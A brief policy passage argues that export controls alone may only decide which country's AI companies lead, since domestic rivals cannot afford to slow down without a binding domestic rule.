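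The leading country also has to use the extra time. But its developers compete with each other, so a company with a domestic rival two months behind can't safely wait a year just because foreign companies are further back. Without a domestic rule that binds them all, export controls may do little more than determine which country's companies lead the race.
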